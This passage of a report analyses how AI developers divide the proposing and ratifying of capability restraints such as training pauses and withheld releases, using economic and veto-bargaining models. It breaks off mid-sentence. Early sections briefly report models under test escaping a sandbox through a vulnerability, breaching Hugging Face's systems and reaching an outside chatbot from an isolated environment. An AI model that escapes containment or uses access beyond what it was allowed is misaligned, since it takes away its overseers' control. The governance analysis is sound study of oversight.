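# Who should propose and who should ratify capability restraints inside AI developers

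## What a capability restraint is and how a developer decides on one

A capability restraint is a decision or rule by which an AI developer limits the training, internal use, release or abilities of an AI system for safety reasons. Examples include pausing training and withholding a finished model from the market. The developers discussed here build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. The developers' two main worries are that a model will give users real help with something like a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and that it will take actions nobody authorised. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal test used a software vulnerability to escape their sandbox, a sealed-off software environment, and breached the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI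 resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

OpenAI and Anthropic both announced restraints in the months that followed. Before a company can announce one, someone has to propose it and someone has to approve it. Whether the same people should do both is a question of corporate design.

### Where the term comes from

Proposals to hold back dangerous technologies are older than today's AI. The computer scientist Bill Joy argued for "relinquishment", meaning limits on developing technologies that are too dangerous, and *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint* takes up his question of whether such limits could ever hold. The term "capability restraint" dates to at least March 2025, when the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used it in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* for one of three "security factors" on which safe AI development depends. He defines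 it as the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it. The other two factors are safety progress, the ability to develop new levels of capability safely, and risk evaluation, the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step would be.

He relates the three in a simple model. Each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave with toxic slime on its walls. Safety progress is the heat-lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is the flashlight, and capability restraint is the explorers' ability to wait until they have cleared the way.

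No developer observes its safety range directly. It estimates the range from tests and can get it wrong in either direction. The result can be a missed restraint, which the danger warranted but the developer did not adopt, or a needless restraint, which the developer adopted although the danger did not warrant it.

Carlsmith uses "capability restraint" for an ability that a whole civilisation can have or lack, and he counts government enforcement, limits on computing power and consumer boycotts among its sources. This report uses the term more narrowly, for a particular decision or rule of one developer. Carlsmith's later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls something close to this individual capability restraint, and distinguishes it from collective restraint, in which several actors slow down through an agreement or under a regulator. A developer with a lead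 can "burn" it by spending the time on safety, and a developer without one can still slow down but will fall behind. The leads are short. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay in November 2026 and called it substantial because only a few months often separate the leading American companies.

The motive is part of the definition. A company that delays a model because it costs too much to run has not restrained itself in this sense, though outsiders may find it hard to tell why it delayed the model.

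### The main forms

A developer can pause a training run. In August 2026, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, OpenAI halted frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). A pause at this stage guards against harm that can occur before the model is released, such as the model escaping during testing or someone stealing its weights (the numbers that determine how it works).

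A developer can also finish a model and hold back its release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Holding back a release does not by itself stop employees from using the model, so the developer needs to decide on internal use separately.

Limiting access is a milder step. Under its written policy, Microsoft may share a model that has novel or advanced capabilities with defined groups of trusted users before making it generally available. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, includes the passage in its comparison of developers' policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

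Finally, a developer can remove an ability. The coding company Magic, whose policy METR also quotes, planned to train its models to refuse requests for harmful help, such as writing code that exploits a security hole, once tests had detected the dangerous skill. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) points out that anyone who holds a model's weights can undo its refusal training. With a similar aim, OpenAI began training its most capable models without internet access in October 2026. Such a model may keep all its skill at breaking into other people's computers, but it cannot reach them if the barrier holds.

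### Rules written in advance and decisions on single cases

Some restraints are standing rules that a developer writes before it has the model they will apply to. The Carnegie Endowment essay describes their usual form as an if-then commitment, in which the developer names a "tripwire" capability and the safeguards it will need if a model has it. Under one such rule, G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, must pause further development of a model's capabilities if it cannot reach the level of security they call for. METR found twelve companies with published safety policies in December 2025. Nine of the policies had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development.

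Other restraints are case decisions, which concern one model or one training run. Anthropic announced both a case decision and a standing rule on 30 November 2026. The case decision moved the early training of its next model from November to January. The standing rule requires Anthropic to wait 14 days before using any newly trained model for research on future models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported.

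Applying a standing rule usually requires further judgement. Under Google DeepMind's policy, a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability is acceptable if the company judges that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough. xAI wrote a more mechanical rule, under which a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted biology and chemistry questions on an internal test. This leaves less to judge in each case, although someone at xAI had to choose the test and the threshold. Developers can also change their rules, and all twelve policies in METR's comparison provide for updates. A company can therefore relax a restraint by editing its policy as well as through a decision about a particular model, so the power to approve edits deserves as much attention as the power to approve releases.

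### Adopting a restraint and lifting it

Ending a restraint is a separate decision from starting one, and it may call for different evidence. OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models in late September 2026, after a system in an environment meant to be internet-free reached an outside chatbot. A reason to worry was enough to justify the pause, but lifting it in October required grounds for thinking that training had become safe enough. When OpenAI resumed training, it replaced the pause with a new restraint, a block on internet access.

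Carlsmith calls the two halves red-lighting and green-lighting, and complains that advocates of restraint tend to neglect the second. He warns against very high absolute standards for lifting a restraint, such as a formal proof of safety, because people die, and disasters unrelated to AI can happen, in years when safe advanced AI might have helped. He puts a living person's background risk of death at about 0.75% a year, and the risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at about 0.1% a year. On those figures, delay remains worthwhile as long as each year cuts the risk from misaligned AI (AI with aims its makers did not intend) by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this is quite easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

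The calculation assumes a worldwide restraint that works perfectly. A single company also has to count the ground it loses while its rivals continue, and its own pause may do little to reduce the total risk. In both cases, whoever has the power to lift the restraint should weigh the downsides of another month of delay against its likely benefits, which requires regular updates on the safety work.

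### Four steps and the people who take them

In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, the economists Fama and Jensen (1983) divide an organisation's decisions into four steps: initiation (making proposals), ratification (choosing which proposals to carry out), implementation (carrying them out), and monitoring (measuring and rewarding the performance of the people responsible). They group initiation and implementation as "decision management", and ratification and monitoring as "decision control". They argue that organisations whose managers do not bear the main financial consequences of their decisions survive partly by separating decision management from decision control.

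A pause in a training run might begin with a researcher who sees alarming test results and writes a proposal. The chief executive might then ratify it, and engineers would stop the run. Monitoring, which is easy to forget, includes checking that the run stays stopped and that nobody has restarted it under another name. It also includes asking later whether those who called for the pause, or refused it, judged well. In this report, to propose is to put a specific restraint or release before those who can approve it, and to ratify is to give or refuse the approval that makes the proposal binding.

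When a danger is too urgent for this sequence, someone with stop authority can halt work immediately without prior approval. Others decide afterwards whether the halt should last.

Six kinds of people or bodies may have a part in these steps:

- Research staff train and test the models. They usually see the warning signs first, and they may also have spent months on the model in question.
- An internal safety group is a body of employees that reviews the evidence on risk and makes recommendations. OpenAI's is the Safety Advisory Group.
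- Executive leadership means the chief executive and those to whom the chief executive delegates decisions. These people answer for revenue as well as safety. Amodei, who announced Anthropic's delay eleven days after the company's stock market debut, wrote of "costly delays".
- A board safety committee is a small group of directors that oversees safety decisions. OpenAI's is the Safety and Security Committee, which now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Zico Kolter chairs it and its remit covers safety and security practices across all of OpenAI.
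- The full board of directors stands above both the executives and the committee, but it often knows less about any one model. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* provides for regular reports to the committee on the technical assessment of models, and for periodic briefings to the full board.
- Outsiders include independent testers, auditors and regulators. Amodei has proposed evaluators who work inside AI companies with access like an employee's, and regulators who can block a release or a training run. Carlsmith goes about as far: he thinks the law should forbid a company to proceed until a neutral third party has certified that it meets clear safety standards.

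A body's name is a poor guide to its power. When OpenAI (2024) set up its Safety and Security Committee, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, so its role was to propose. Its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, one of the people it was supposed to oversee.

### What happens if nobody acts

The default is what happens if nobody makes a proposal or no proposal wins approval. Suppose a company plans to release a model on Friday and its safety group has not finished testing. If the company's practice is to release unless someone stops it, the model goes out on Friday unless somebody proposes a delay and gets it approved in time. If its practice is not to release until someone approves, the model is held back, and the people who want to release it have to make their case.

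Whoever wants to depart from a developer's default has to propose the change and argue for it. If the default is to release a capability, that burden falls on the people who are worried about it and want a restraint. If the default is to hold back, those who want to release the capability have to justify doing so, and they may have to submit a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough to proceed.

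Saying that "the chief executive has the final say" therefore means little without knowing the default. A chief executive who does nothing allows the model's release if release is the default, and holds the model back if restraint is the default. Similarly, a safety committee with the power to refuse can block a release if it reviews proposed releases, but its refusal removes an obstacle to release if it reviews proposed restraints. Delay and indecision lead to missed restraints when release is the default and to needless restraints when holding back is the default.

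Both arrangements exist on paper. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to proceed with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable, which makes holding back the default. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from internal use to public release. Many if-then rules switch from one default to the other once a condition is met. Amazon's policy, as METR quotes it, rules out deploying a model that has crossed a critical capability threshold until adequate safeguards are in place, but does not hold back a model below it. Under such a rule, whoever decides whether a model has crossed the threshold also decides which default applies, and this may be a team of testers whom nobody thinks of as ratifiers.

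Defaults also determine how a restraint ends. As announced, Anthropic's training delay ends in January unless someone decides otherwise. Amodei said he could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Meta's policy sets no such date for a model that poses a critical risk. Development stops until the company has identified adequate safeguards, so someone has to justify restarting it.

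The question of who should propose and who should ratify a capability restraint comes apart into five smaller ones:

1. Who may propose a restraint, or a release? If only executives can put a restraint on the agenda, a researcher's warning counts for something only when an executive takes it up.
2. Who must approve it, and does any one person's refusal settle the matter?
3. Who appoints the people who approve, and who can dismiss them? A safety group whose members all owe their jobs to the chief executive may hesitate to oppose a launch that the chief executive wants.
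4. What do they see? Those who ratify may have the raw test results and direct contact with the testers, or only a summary from the team that wants approval.
5. What happens if they do nothing, both when a restraint might begin and when it might end?

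## Economic theory: why firms separate proposing from approving

Economists have mostly studied the split between proposing and approving as a way to protect investors' money. The worry behind it goes back at least to Adam Smith. *The Invention of Corporate Governance* (Ma and Shleifer, 2025) quotes his warning that directors who manage other people's money will not watch over it as anxiously as partners watch over their own. It is less clear whether this split also protects people who have no money in the company.

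### Deciders who do not bear the consequences

A company promises most of the people it deals with a specified payment, such as wages for employees or interest for lenders. Any remaining profit or loss belongs to what Fama and Jensen call residual claimants, who in a large listed company are the shareholders. The executives usually own only a small part of the shares, so most of the loss from a bad project falls on other people. Fama and Jensen therefore hypothesise that such organisations survive partly by separating decision management, which includes proposing, from decision control, which includes ratifying. An executive may still propose some decisions and ratify others, but no one person has exclusive rights to do both for the same decision.

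Shareholders know too little to make every decision in a large company, because the useful knowledge is scattered among many employees and much of it is hard to pass on. The company does better if the people with the knowledge make the proposals and carry them out. Those people can then favour themselves, but requiring someone else's approval limits this while still using their knowledge. Senior managers ratify and monitor junior managers' proposals, colleagues pick up information about each other, and a board can hire, fire and pay the executives and ratify their most important decisions. Auditors apply the same principle on a small scale when they recommend that an employee who bills customers should not also record the payments.

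Fama and Jensen make an exception for organisations they call noncomplex, in which one person or a few people hold nearly all the knowledge relevant to decisions. It is efficient for the same people to propose and approve, because a separate approver would know too little to judge the proposals. Restricted ownership then replaces separate approval as the safeguard. If only the deciders (or their relatives and close associates) hold the residual claims, as in a family firm or a small partnership, the deciders bear the losses from their own mistakes. The drawback is that the owners cannot spread their wealth across many companies and may avoid worthwhile risks. Size is only a rough guide to whether an organisation is noncomplex. A small research university can be complex because its knowledge is spread across the faculty, while a mutual fund with enormous assets may be noncomplex because only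 a few people need the relevant knowledge. Fama and Jensen also expect a small start-up to separate the roles once it takes outside venture capital.

Their evidence is a survey of how corporations, partnerships, mutual funds and nonprofits organise themselves. It fits the hypothesis well but shows much less about how well boards do the job. Ma and Shleifer recount that by 1986 Jensen himself was criticising boards for serving incumbent managers instead of disciplining them.

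### When outsiders bear the harm

Fama and Jensen say an organisation survives when it delivers what its customers want at the lowest price while covering its costs. A capability restraint looks poor by that measure because shareholders pay for it in delayed revenue, while the cyberattack or epidemic it averts would mostly have hurt people with no stake in the company. Shareholders would bear some of the harm through lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. Because the rest would fall on others, a board that is perfectly loyal to its shareholders may reject a restraint that the danger warranted.

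Ma and Shleifer sort the problems that corporate governance tries to solve into four kinds: low effort, perquisites, excessive growth and self-dealing. In all four, managers benefit at the shareholders' expense. Excessive growth is the closest to the case of AI. An executive who rushes out a model for glory or market share may hurt the shareholders as well as the public, and an independent ratifier would then protect both. But under this scheme, a chief executive who holds back a profitable model to protect the public also counts as a problem. Jensen and Meckling, whose 1976 article shaped the modern field, counted charitable contributions among managers' perquisites. If the executives are more cautious than the shareholders, separating proposal from approval lets the shareholders' board overrule them.

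One reply is that shareholders may not want their company to endanger anyone. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales have proposed that companies should pursue whatever goals their shareholders have, including goals other than profit. Ma and Shleifer, who report the proposal, doubt that it changes much in practice, because it has been hard to find shareholder goals that involve deliberately lowering a company's market value.

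The exception for small firms does not apply to AI developers either. It depends on founders bearing the losses from their own mistakes, and a founder who owned every share of an AI company would still bear only a small fraction of the harm from a stolen or misused model. Nonprofits are a better comparison, and Fama and Jensen expect even very small ones to separate proposing from approving. In a small theatre company, the artistic director may have all the relevant knowledge and make all the important proposals, but a board still chooses and evaluates the director because the money at stake came from donors.

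So it matters a great deal whom the ratifiers answer to. A board elected by shareholders answers to the people who pay for restraints, and the threat of a takeover or a contested vote makes it more responsive to them. Such a board is well placed to stop a release that could ruin the company, but has less reason to stop one whose damage will never appear in its accounts.

A nonprofit board does not answer to shareholders or face the threat of a takeover. According to Fama and Jensen, such boards usually have few or no insiders as voting members, approve their own new members, and consist largely of substantial donors, whose gifts show other donors that they take the job seriously. This arrangement protects donations, but the people a dangerous model would hurt are mostly not donors and cannot remove a director. A nonprofit whose endowment consists mainly of the developer's own shares is also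 effectively a residual claimant, and loses money with every delay.

A third possibility is a trust whose trustees appoint some or all of the directors but have no claim on the profits. This removes the trustees' financial reason to oppose a restraint, but also their financial reason to pay attention. Fama and Jensen do not discuss this form, but their remarks on the Roman Catholic Church may be relevant. It was the only donor-financed organisation they knew of that lacked a board of major donors with real control. They thought that the clergy's vows, specialised training and lifetime contracts partly made up for this by tying the priests' interests to those of the donors. Trustees would also need something to bind them to their role. This would include a ban on owning the company's shares, and might include a duty to publish their reasons.

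### Formal and real authority

Even if the right people have the power to approve, they may have little influence over what happens. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. The gap between the two comes from differences in what people know.

In their model a principal, such as a board, and an agent, such as a chief executive, can carry out one of several projects or none at all. The projects look alike at first, and at least one would be very bad for each party, so neither wants to choose blindly. Both put effort into finding out more. The board learns what every project would bring with probability E, and the executive does so with probability e. Their favourites may differ. If the executive's favourite goes ahead, the board can expect only a fraction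 α of the profit B that its own favourite would have earned. When the board has formal authority, its expected profit, before counting the cost of its effort, is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

The first term covers cases in which the board knows enough to choose for itself. The second covers cases in which only the executive does. The board then approves the executive's proposal, because it is better on average than doing nothing and the board has no basis for choosing another. Suppose the board learns enough to choose in 20% of cases and the executive in 80%. The board then chooses for itself in 20% of cases and approves the executive's choice in 64%. In the remaining 16%, neither knows enough and nothing happens.

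Overload and urgency give the executive still more real authority. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it is finished. Directors who first hear of a model a week before its launch are in much the same position.

The result depends on the executive's favourite project doing the board no harm, an assumption that often fails for dangerous AI. Aghion and Tirole relax it in a footnote by adding a project that would leave the board worse off and supposing that the board can check any evidence it receives. An uninformed board can then refuse to approve anything until the executive produces evidence that rules out the bad project. This is essentially the reasoning behind a safety case. An approver who knows little can still be useful if the default is to hold back and the proposer's evidence can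 be checked, but evidence about how a new model will behave often can't be.

Closer supervision can also discourage initiative. The executive gains from investigating only when the board does not choose for itself, so the more often the board chooses for itself, the less the executive investigates. Likewise, a safety researcher has little reason to spend three weeks on the evidence for a restraint if executives nearly always substitute their own judgement. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with ordinary monitoring, where everybody knows in advance what counts as wrong (embezzlement, for example) and more checking improves behaviour. Checking whether staff have complied with a standing rule resembles ordinary monitoring, while a case decision about an unfamiliar model is closer to the situation Aghion and Tirole describe.

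A board can also let work begin without approval and keep the right to stop it. In Aghion and Tirole's version, the board steps in only if the expected gain from changing course exceeds the cost of reversal, so it lets smaller mistakes stand. A developer that reviews training runs after they have started may therefore accept risks it would have refused beforehand. This arrangement doesn't help if the harm is irreversible, as when someone has already copied the weights.

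### What a biased expert reveals

An approver who knows less can ask the proposer for information. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much an expert will reveal when lying carries no penalty, nobody can verify what the expert says, and the expert wants something slightly different from the listener. *Advising and Monitoring CEOs* (Baldenius, Melumad and Meng, 2010) summarises their finding that the expert can credibly report only a range containing the truth. The ranges become coarser as the two parties' preferences diverge.

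To see why, suppose the right level of access for a new model is a number between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and that only management knows it. The safety committee wants the right level, but management always wants a level 10 points higher. If the committee believed precise reports, management would add 10 to each of them, so the committee cannot believe them. Management can credibly report only whether the right level is below or above 30, and the committee then chooses the midpoint of that range, 15 or 65. When the right level is exactly 30, management wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it has no reason to lie about the range. The committee's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about 18 points, compared with 10 if it let management decide.

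On these numbers, the committee does better to delegate. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein 2002) shows that this holds more generally when preferences differ only a little, because the listener loses more from imprecise advice than from the expert's bias. When the gap is wide, delegating is worse. If management wants 30 points more than the committee, no message from management is credible. The committee then does best to choose 50 every time, with a typical error of 29 points, compared with 30 if it delegates.

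Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. That exception could plausibly cover a release that earns the company billions and puts outsiders at risk, so the finding does not necessarily count against a committee whose main power is to refuse. Other economists, using different models, have reached different conclusions about vetoes. The answer depends largely on what happens after a refusal and who controls the agenda.

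Many decisions about AI models are yes or no, and this changes the result. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen, 2014) models such a decision, with an expert who leans towards yes. Suppose a bad release does 19 times as much harm as a good release does good. The committee should then approve only if it is at least 95% sure that the model is safe. An executive who shares fully in the harm but gets twice the benefit from a good release will recommend approval at about 90%, so a recommendation tells the committee only that the probability is above 90%. If the probability averages over 95% in such cases, the committee should follow the recommendation, even though it would have refused some of those models had it seen the data. Advice and delegation then lead to the same releases. If the executive's bias is so large that a recommendation means little, and the committee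 would reject the model without advice, it does better to keep the decision and refuse.

The comparison changes again if the committee has its own evidence. Garfagnini and colleagues model a case in which both parties have equally good evidence, and find that the approver does best to hear the expert's advice and then decide. This works better than handing over the decision in doubtful cases, and better than a rule that both must vote yes. Under that rule, the expert's yes matters only if the approver also votes yes, so the expert has less reason to be careful.

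Management may also control which facts anyone discovers. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, an article in the *American Economic Review*, considers an expert who chooses what to investigate. An expert who will also make the decision finds out what is best for the expert. When the expert has to persuade someone else, that person discounts self-serving advice, so under some conditions the expert will gather information that is equally useful to both. Requiring approval may therefore influence which tests the developer runs, which is a reason to require it even if the approver seldom refuses.

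An intermediary can also help. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* describes a minister who hears a junior official's views through a senior official with the opposite bias. For some levels of disagreement, this works better for the minister than delegating the decision, because the senior official's filtering makes it easier for the junior official to be truthful. An internal safety group that leans towards caution might similarly help a board that hears from an eager product team. The effect depends on how far each side leans, which no developer can measure very precisely.

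### The friendly board

So far, the expert has withheld information only to influence the decision. Executives may also withhold it to protect their jobs. Adams and Ferreira (2003), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, start from the fact that most boards both advise the chief executive and decide whether to dismiss him. A board that knows more gives better advice, which raises the value of the executive's shares. It can also judge his competence more accurately, which can only endanger his job, since the job is safe to begin with.

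In the model, the executive gets a private signal of whether conditions favour a new project. An able executive's signal is always right, while a less able one's is sometimes wrong. He decides whether to share it with the board, which adds its own expertise and recommends for or against the project. Later, with a probability that Adams and Ferreira call its monitoring intensity, the board investigates the actual conditions. If the executive shared his signal and it proves wrong, the board concludes that he lacks ability and replaces him. If he did not share it, the board has nothing to compare with the actual conditions.

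The executive is therefore candid only if the chance of an investigation is low enough. Suppose that better advice would add $1 million to the value of his shares. Suppose also that, if the board investigates, having been candid adds a one-in-four chance of losing a job he values at $20 million, an expected loss of $5 million. Ignoring what his shares would gain if the board found a better successor, he will talk as long as the chance of an investigation is at most 20%, and say nothing if it is higher. Owning more shares would raise this threshold, and valuing the job more would lower it.

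The board can respond by limiting its scrutiny enough that the executive keeps sharing information. Adams and Ferreira call this lighter monitoring friendliness and show that shareholders can benefit from it. In other cases, securing the executive's candour would mean giving up too much scrutiny, and the board does better to monitor closely and do without the information. Using 1998 data on 358 large American companies, they report some evidence consistent with the relationship their model predicts between executives' incentives and the intensity of monitoring. They concede that it would be difficult to test whether managers really withhold information. Board minutes can provide more direct evidence on that question.

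A board safety committee that depends on management's briefings is probably in a worse position than the board in the model. Its advice concerns risk, so it may add little to the value of an executive's shares, while candour could lose him a launch and his reputation for good judgement. Even moderate scrutiny might therefore lead him to tell the committee less. The committee could go easier on management in return for fuller information. The friendly board in the model judges that bargain by its effect on the company's value, but when a safety committee becomes less willing to refuse, much of the resulting harm falls on people outside the company, who had no part in the bargain.

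One could reply that the committee need not rely on the chief executive. Adams and Ferreira examine separating the advisers from the monitors, much as several European countries divide a company's board in two. An executive can then speak freely to the advisers without risking his job. But this presumably works only while the advisers keep what they hear to themselves, and a safety committee needs that same information.

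Giving the committee its own means of investigating looks more promising. In Baldenius and colleagues' model, some directors monitor the chief executive by trying to uncover what he knows. When they succeed, he can no longer slant the decision, even if he has the formal right to make it. Monitoring leaves these directors less time to discover things the executive does not know, which is an argument for giving them technical staff. Baldenius and colleagues also consider how an executive might fight back by choosing complex projects that outsiders find hard to follow, and frontier models are hard to follow even if no one chose them for that reason.

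Staff who report directly to the committee need protection, because they then face the executive's dilemma about candour. Fama and Jensen expected boards to seek information about top managers from the managers below them. To keep that information coming, they thought top managers should be protected from reprisals by one another and dismissed only with the board's consent. A developer could apply the same rule to the head of its internal safety group and give that person a direct line to the committee, as some banks do for their chief risk officers.

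Such staff still have to get their information from the teams that build the models. Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate may withhold information from a superior who could use it to overrule him, particularly if their interests differ widely. A researcher who expects the committee's staff to block a project may tell them as little as possible. Staff who can run their own tests on the model depend less on the researcher, though somebody still has to tell them that the model exists and how the company plans to use it.

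## Formal models: how agenda control, defaults and repeated approval change the outcome

A board that knows everything its chief executive knows can still approve a much weaker restraint than it wanted. Political scientists and economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly in local budgeting and presidential vetoes. Their models reduce a decision to who makes the offer, who can refuse it, and what happens after a refusal.

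### Take it or leave it

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, started from American towns where a school board or public agency proposes a budget and residents vote yes or no. Nobody else can put a budget on the ballot, so residents must choose between the proposal and whatever the law prescribes if the vote fails, which may be last year's budget or no budget at all. Romer and Rosenthal call the proposer the agenda setter and assume that it wants to spend as much as possible, so it proposes the largest budget that a majority will accept instead of the fallback.

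One of their examples is a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more the voters will agree to spend on a new one. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend the same new bridge whatever the old one's condition, provided a new one was worth building at all. The department gets the extra money because it can threaten to leave the voters with the old bridge if they reject its proposal.

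The logic is the same with one approver and a single scale. Suppose each side prefers outcomes closer to its own ideal, and the approver accepts anything at least as close to its ideal as the default. If the approver's ideal is p and the default is q, the approver accepts anything from q to 2p − q, the point equally far from p on the other side. The proposer picks the point it likes best within this range, and proposes nothing if that point is the default. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) uses this range to analyse the American president's veto.

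### A chief executive, a board and a safety group

Suppose restraints on a new model run from 0 (no restraint) to 10 (a full stop). The chief executive's ideal is 2, the board's is 7 and the internal safety group's is 8. These numbers are invented, and in this example all three parties know them.

| Who proposes | Who ratifies | Default | Levels the ratifier accepts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
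| Chief executive (2) | Board (7) | 0 | 0 to 10 | 2 |
| Chief executive (2) | Board (7) | 10 | 4 to 10 | 4 |
| Safety group (8) | Chief executive (2) | 0 | 0 to 4 | 4 |
| Safety group (8) | Chief executive (2) | 10 | 0 to 10 | 8 |
| Safety group (8) | Board (7) | 0 | 0 to 10 | 8 |
| Safety group (8) | Board (7) | 10 | 4 to 10 | 8 |

In the first row, the board wants 7 and gets 2. It could refuse, but then it would get 0, which it likes even less. If the default is a full stop, the chief executive needs the board's agreement to release anything and has to offer at least 4. A developer that requires a safety case before release has moved its default toward a full stop.

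When the board ratifies, letting the safety group propose instead of the chief executive raises the outcome from 2 to 8 under one default and from 4 to 8 under the other. Changing the default while the chief executive proposes raises it by only 2. This ranking depends on the board being close to the safety group. If the board's ideal were 4, it would accept either side's favourite under both defaults, but it would prefer the chief executive's 2 to the safety group's 8. In cases like these, a board that can only accept or reject a proposal does best when the proposer's views are close to its own.

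The strictest default does not produce the strictest outcome when the chief executive proposes. If the default is 7, the board refuses anything weaker and the outcome is 7. If the default is 5, the board would reject anything the chief executive would prefer, so the outcome is 5. A default of 10 yields only 4, because the board dislikes a complete halt enough to accept a weak restraint instead. A developer might therefore get more restraint from a default the board finds acceptable, such as access for a limited group of vetted users, than from a complete ban on release.

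Romer and Rosenthal make the same point about "zero-base" budgeting, a reform meant to cut waste by making government programmes periodically justify their spending from nothing. If legislators cannot tolerate a budget of zero for an important programme, the agency can ask for more than it could if the fall-back were a moderate sum. They suggested testing their model on school budgets in Oregon, where each district could spend a base amount, tied to its 1916 spending, without asking the voters. The model predicts that districts with a low base will spend more than similar districts with a high one.

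In their model, the law generally fixes the default and the setter cannot change it. An AI developer, however, can change its own defaults. A chief executive who could choose the default in the example before making the proposal would set it somewhere between 0 and 2 and get exactly 2, so the board's approval would not affect the outcome.

### When the board can write its own proposal

So far the board could only accept or refuse a proposal, which students of legislatures call a closed rule. *Collective Decision Making And Standing Committees* (Gilligan and Krehbiel, 1987) defines an open rule as one that lets the parent body choose any alternative to the policy a committee brings it. A board with this power replaces every proposal with 7.

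The power to amend helps the board only if it receives a proposal. With a default of 0, the chief executive knows that the board would change a proposal of 2 into 7, and so prefers not to propose anything. The outcome is 0, which is worse for the board than the 2 it would have got by promising not to amend. With a default of 10, the chief executive needs the board to act and so makes a proposal, and the outcome is 7. The safety group would make a proposal in either case and get 7, one point less than under the closed rule.

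If the board can introduce its own proposal and needs nobody else's consent, it gets 7 whatever the default. If the chief executive can veto the proposal, the outcome is 4 with a default of 0 and 7 with a default of 10. If the chief executive instead controls what reaches the board, a default of 0 leads to an outcome of 0, so a veto is less damaging to the board than agenda control. The chief executive, whose ideal is 2, likes 0 and 4 equally because they are the same distance from that ideal.

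A right to make proposals may still go unused. The US House of Representatives has a procedure, the discharge petition, for taking a bill away from a committee that has not acted on it, but members seldom use it. *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* examines why, and why committees keep their influence when a majority on the floor can rewrite their bills. Part of its explanation is that committee members take part in the conference that settles differences between the two chambers, so they can adjust a bill after the floor has voted. Executives may have a similar advantage when they carry out a board's decision. A board that votes for "limited access", for example, has settled little if management later decides how many customers that allows.

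The example leaves out how amending proposals affects the safety group's incentive to investigate. Gilligan and Krehbiel treat committees as a way for the parent body to obtain information that is hard to get. By Aghion and Tirole's reasoning, a safety group will investigate less if the board rewrites its proposals. The board may do better to accept 8 from a well-informed group than to insist on 7 and receive poorer advice.

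### Refusals and second offers

If everyone knows everyone else's preferences, nobody makes an offer that will fail. Cameron and McCarty conclude that one therefore cannot infer how strong a veto is from how often it is used. In the second row of the table, the board never refuses anything, yet its power to refuse moves the outcome from 2 to 4. A safety committee that has approved every release may have forced management to prepare safer ones, or may have had no influence. To tell which, one would have to see what management planned before it knew what the committee would accept.

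A veto is weaker when someone else can override it, because the proposer then has to satisfy only the more lenient of the two. Suppose the default is 10, the safety group can veto the chief executive's proposals, and the board can overrule the group. The safety group would accept nothing below 6, but the board would accept 4, so the chief executive proposes 4 and the safety group's veto makes no difference.

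Cameron and McCarty report a result by David Primo that, when both sides know each other's preferences, an approver gains nothing by refusing the first offer and waiting for a better one. The proposer makes the same offer every time because it knows that the approver will do no better by waiting.

The proposer's best strategy can change when it is unsure what the approver wants. Suppose a safety group wants a full stop (10), the default is 0, and the chief executive's ideal is either 4 or 7. The group could offer 8, which either type of executive would accept. If it opens with 10 and plans to come down to 8 after a refusal, a patient executive whose ideal is 7 will wait for the 8. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, show that the proposer may do better by opening low. The group offers slightly less than 4, and an executive whose ideal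 is 4 accepts. A patient executive whose ideal is 7 refuses, because the 10 they expect next is slightly closer to their ideal. After a refusal, the group knows the ideal is 7 and can hold out for 10. This strategy beats a flat offer of 8 if the chance that the executive's ideal is 7 is above two-thirds. The same model also has equilibria in which the proposer gives way quickly and loses nearly all its bargaining power, so the outcome depends heavily on what each side expects of the other.

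A proposer who is unsure what the approver will accept can also offer a menu of options. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) models this arrangement. The approver may pick any option or refuse them all, and it frequently gets exactly what it wanted. The proposer gives up some control over the outcome in return for a lower risk of refusal.

Boards usually vote by majority, and this can make them easier to manage than a single approver. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, consider a setter who makes several proposals in turn, each against whatever the last vote left in place, until a deadline. Their example has three voters and four options, which could be three directors and four release plans. The chief executive ranks the plans A, B, C, D, and plan D is in force. The directors' rankings, from best to worst, are:

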